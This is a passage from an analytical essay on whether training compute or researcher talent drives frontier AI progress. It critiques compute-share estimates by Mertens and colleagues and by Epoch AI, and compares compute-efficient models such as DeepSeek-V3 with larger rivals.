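Compute alone accounts for more than 100% of the improvement. By a related calculation, it explains 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. Mertens and colleagues round these figures to 80–90% for the frontier as a whole. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

If that is right, it weakens the case that key researchers are scarce, because a company effect of +0.3 would leave little room for a few exceptional researchers to matter.

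### Problems with the frontier estimate

The result for the frontier depends on two models, and neither is a good choice. Llama 2 70B was not at the frontier when it came out in July 2023. GPT-4 had come out four months earlier and, by Epoch AI's estimate, had used 25 times as much compute. OpenAI has never disclosed the compute used for GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues took estimates of its size and training data from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that tracks AI models. Those estimates imply about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which came out later and is among the largest models it lists, used an eighth of that.

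These choices produce the claim that frontier compute grew 5,000-fold. If GPT-4.5 used about as much compute as Grok 4, the growth since GPT-4 was only about 24-fold. In the equation, 24-fold growth would add 1.1 to the log-odds instead of 2.9.

Mertens and colleagues knew that the LifeArchitect.ai figures were uncertain, so they repeated the analysis without them. In that version, the best late model was DeepSeek-V3, and compute was again the largest contributor, at +1.5. They put V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, but DeepSeek's published figures imply about 10^24.5 (3.3 × 10^24). Their figure matches a calculation that counts all 671 billion of V3's parameters, although each token uses only 37 billion. With the lower figure and the same β, compute would contribute about 0.5 of a total rise of 1.8. Counting every parameter would also make DeepSeek look 18 times less efficient with V3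 than it was, which probably helps explain why it comes last in the table of companies.

The estimates also change a lot when the sample is limited to large models. For the 61 largest from major developers, β is 0.47, and the formula for M then makes shared progress worth about 50 times as much compute, rather than 7.5 times. Errors in the compute figures tend to push β down and are probably worst for large models, so 0.47 may be too low. Even so, it's hard to be confident about a share of 80–90%.

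Most of the 809 models come from a public leaderboard, where 770 entries are versions of just 211 base models, so they aren't 809 separate experiments either. Fine-tuning a model for fiction can make it worse at exams, which lowers its apparent efficiency even though its compute stays the same. Some of the 41-fold spread may come from fine-tuning of this sort.

Most of the analysis uses one benchmark. On another, a test of competition mathematics, compute explained a slightly smaller share at the frontier, 73–75%. Shared progress was equivalent to using 11 times the compute, and the spread within companies was 186-fold.

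The data stop in March 2025. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they couldn't measure how much compute those models use while answering. Leaving them out for this reason is sensible, but it removes the biggest new method of the period. When they put the reasoning models back in, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor.

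### What compute can't explain

Better data would fix many of these problems, but not all. Investors fund compute for teams they believe in, so success that began with people can show up in a regression as an effect of compute.

Anthropic is a good example. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) estimated that training Claude 2 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have made it the third-largest training run up to then. Anthropic was two years old and had started with no chips, but its founders had built GPT-3, and that reputation helped them raise the money for compute. In the equation, Claude 2's score would count mainly as an effect of compute.

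Using that much compute also takes skill. Meta's team restarted the training of OPT-175B at least 35 times, and a weaker team might have given up and released a smaller model. The failed run then wouldn't appear in the data, and the smaller model would look like evidence that small models score lower.

The equation also can't show who invents things. If one researcher publishes a method that halves the compute needed for a given score, and every laboratory adopts it within a few months, δ_t rises for everyone and her company's ν_j stays the same. Without her, shared progress might have been half as large, but ν_j would still be unchanged. The regression would look the same whether the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress came from thousands of people or from ten.

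Some of the benefit credited to compute may come from inventions. Epoch AI points out that the Transformer saved more compute on large models than on small ones. An invention like that makes each extra unit of compute more valuable, so it raises β. Mertens and colleagues estimate that β rose from 0.64 to about 0.80 over the three periods, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true change could be zero or twice as large.

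So the study is decent evidence that a lab with little compute will struggle to have the best model, but very weak evidence about whether the field would advance as fast without its best researchers.

### Making up for a tenth of the compute

In April 2026, Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. It asked whether a laboratory could compete with a rival that has ten times as much compute by inventing better methods, copying the rival's methods, or training on the rival's outputs. Each of these can close the gap only if it helps the laboratory with less compute more than it helps the rival, because if both become twice as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

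A shortage of chips may encourage invention. A laboratory with few chips has a strong reason to look for savings, and it can take risks on a small training run that would be reckless on a huge one. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek's methods as examples. But testing ideas also takes compute, especially testing whether they still work at a large scale.

Richer laboratories can also pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. The difference is still about twofold after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Compute and talent are hard to separate partly because the laboratories with the most chips can usually outbid the rest for researchers.

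Copying helps both sides. OpenAI can read DeepSeek's papers and download its models, but DeepSeek can't do either with OpenAI's best work. Epoch AI also cites an economics finding that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms with similar technology spend 10% more on research. It admits that market value is a poor stand-in for compute, but thinks an effect of that size is unlikely to make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

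Laboratories usually use most of their compute for experiments, and that share limits how much they could gain by copying. Suppose two laboratories each use 80% of their compute for experiments and 20% for the final training run, and one has ten times as much compute as the other. If copying let the smaller one skip experiments entirely, it could put all its compute into the final run, which would then be half the size of its rival's instead of a tenth. The heavy spending of MiniMax and Zhipu AI on experiments suggests that copying saves much less in practice.

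Epoch AI takes distillation more seriously than any other method, though it guesses that the saving is only several-fold. It concludes that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

A weakness of the argument is that it mostly judges the three methods one at a time, when their effects could multiply. A laboratory that saved a factor of three by distillation, two by copying and 1.5 by its own inventions would have made up a factor of nine. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can't rule out a poorer laboratory catching up, particularly after a breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

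Epoch AI thinks the Chinese lag has stayed fairly steady because the gap in compute has too. On this view, the lag should grow over the next two or three years, because American companies are now building enormous data centres while export controls limit China's supply of chips. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said the gap may already be widening. The growing gap on private benchmarks supports this prediction, but AISI's hacking tests are evidence against it.

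### Where new methods come from

Epoch AI also notes that scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer all came from Google or OpenAI, which had more compute than nearly anyone else.

Cottier and colleagues counted such inventions more systematically in 2023. They took a list of techniques from a survey of large language models and traced each to the earliest paper that described it. Then they checked which ones the developers of the ten largest publicly documented models had used. Google's inventions, not counting DeepMind's, were the most widely used. OpenAI's appeared about a third as often, followed by Meta's and DeepMind's. The leading Chinese companies contributed little.

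The count probably favours big companies a little, because Google and DeepMind built some of the ten models and used their own techniques in them. The count also stops in June 2023, before DeepSeek had published anything important. Since then, developers in several countries have adopted DeepSeek's small experts and its reinforcement learning algorithm. A list from 2026 would have a smaller American share, though Google would surely still rank high.

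A bigger problem is that an invention from a rich laboratory may not have needed much compute. Google's researchers trained the larger of their first two Transformers in three and a half days on eight chips, which many universities could have afforded in 2017. Rotary position encoding came from a small Chinese company. Scaling laws did need a lot of compute, because researchers had to train models of many sizes to find them. Developing o1 probably took a lot of compute too.

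Google's advantage with the Transformer was therefore more likely its people than its chips. Epoch AI acknowledges this objection but replies that rich laboratories still made these inventions. They did, but rich laboratories can also hire the best people, so the history of inventions fits pool scarcity at least as well as the view that only compute is scarce.

### Strong models on small budgets

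If compute decided everything, a model trained with a tenth of the leader's compute would never come close. Epoch AI's tables contain several that did:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 124 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
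| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and scored four points higher with less than a tenth of the compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods halve the compute needed about every eight months, which would save only about a third in five months. Most of the difference must have another cause. One is that DeepSeek-V3 used a mixture-of-experts design, while Llama 3.1 405B was a dense model.

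The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but if they are roughly right, xAI used over seven times as much compute as OpenAI and got a lower score. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. Together with Meta's disappointing Llama 4, this suggests that having the most compute doesn't guarantee having the best model.

These comparisons favor the followers because the pairs are extreme and some of the models the followers matched used compute inefficiently. For instance, Kimi K2.5 used about a tenth of GPT-5's compute and scored two points lower.

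Estimates suggest that the compute needed to match an old result falls even faster. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model that could score at least 15% on MMLU-Pro. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach that score fell 50-fold over the period they studied, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. A 50-fold drop over two years means the compute needed halves about every four months, twice as fast as Ho and colleagues estimated.

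Even the 50-fold figure is misleading, though. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by removing parts of a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining the rest on 94 billion tokens, with the original as its teacher. The retraining took about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which matches the figure that Mertens and colleagues use. But Nvidia had trained the original on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more than five times as much as Flan-UL2 took, so there was no saving if the original is counted.

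The saving is still useful to a follower, because a developer that can download or query someone else's large model doesn't pay to train it. Epoch AI has found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year or less, so the benefits of a breakthrough spread quickly. But these savings are only possible after someone else has trained the large model.

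The measured lags give a rough test of whether compute alone determines how fast followers catch up. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, triples its compute every year, and improves its methods at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. Together, these gains are equivalent to multiplying its compute by about 8.5 each year, so it should match the leader's current results in about 13 months.

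Zhipu AI has had less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute, but its GLM-5.2 was only four to seven months behind on AISI's hacking tests. Even on private benchmarks, the best open-weight models are eight to ten months behind. The estimate of 13 months is crude, but the followers still seem to be catching up faster than their compute alone would allow. If the extra speed comes from the skill of their own researchers, it is evidence against pool scarcity, because few of them have worked at a leading American laboratory. But the speed could instead come from distillation, in which case it would not be evidence against scarcity, and Zhipu AI hasn't published enough about its training data for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.
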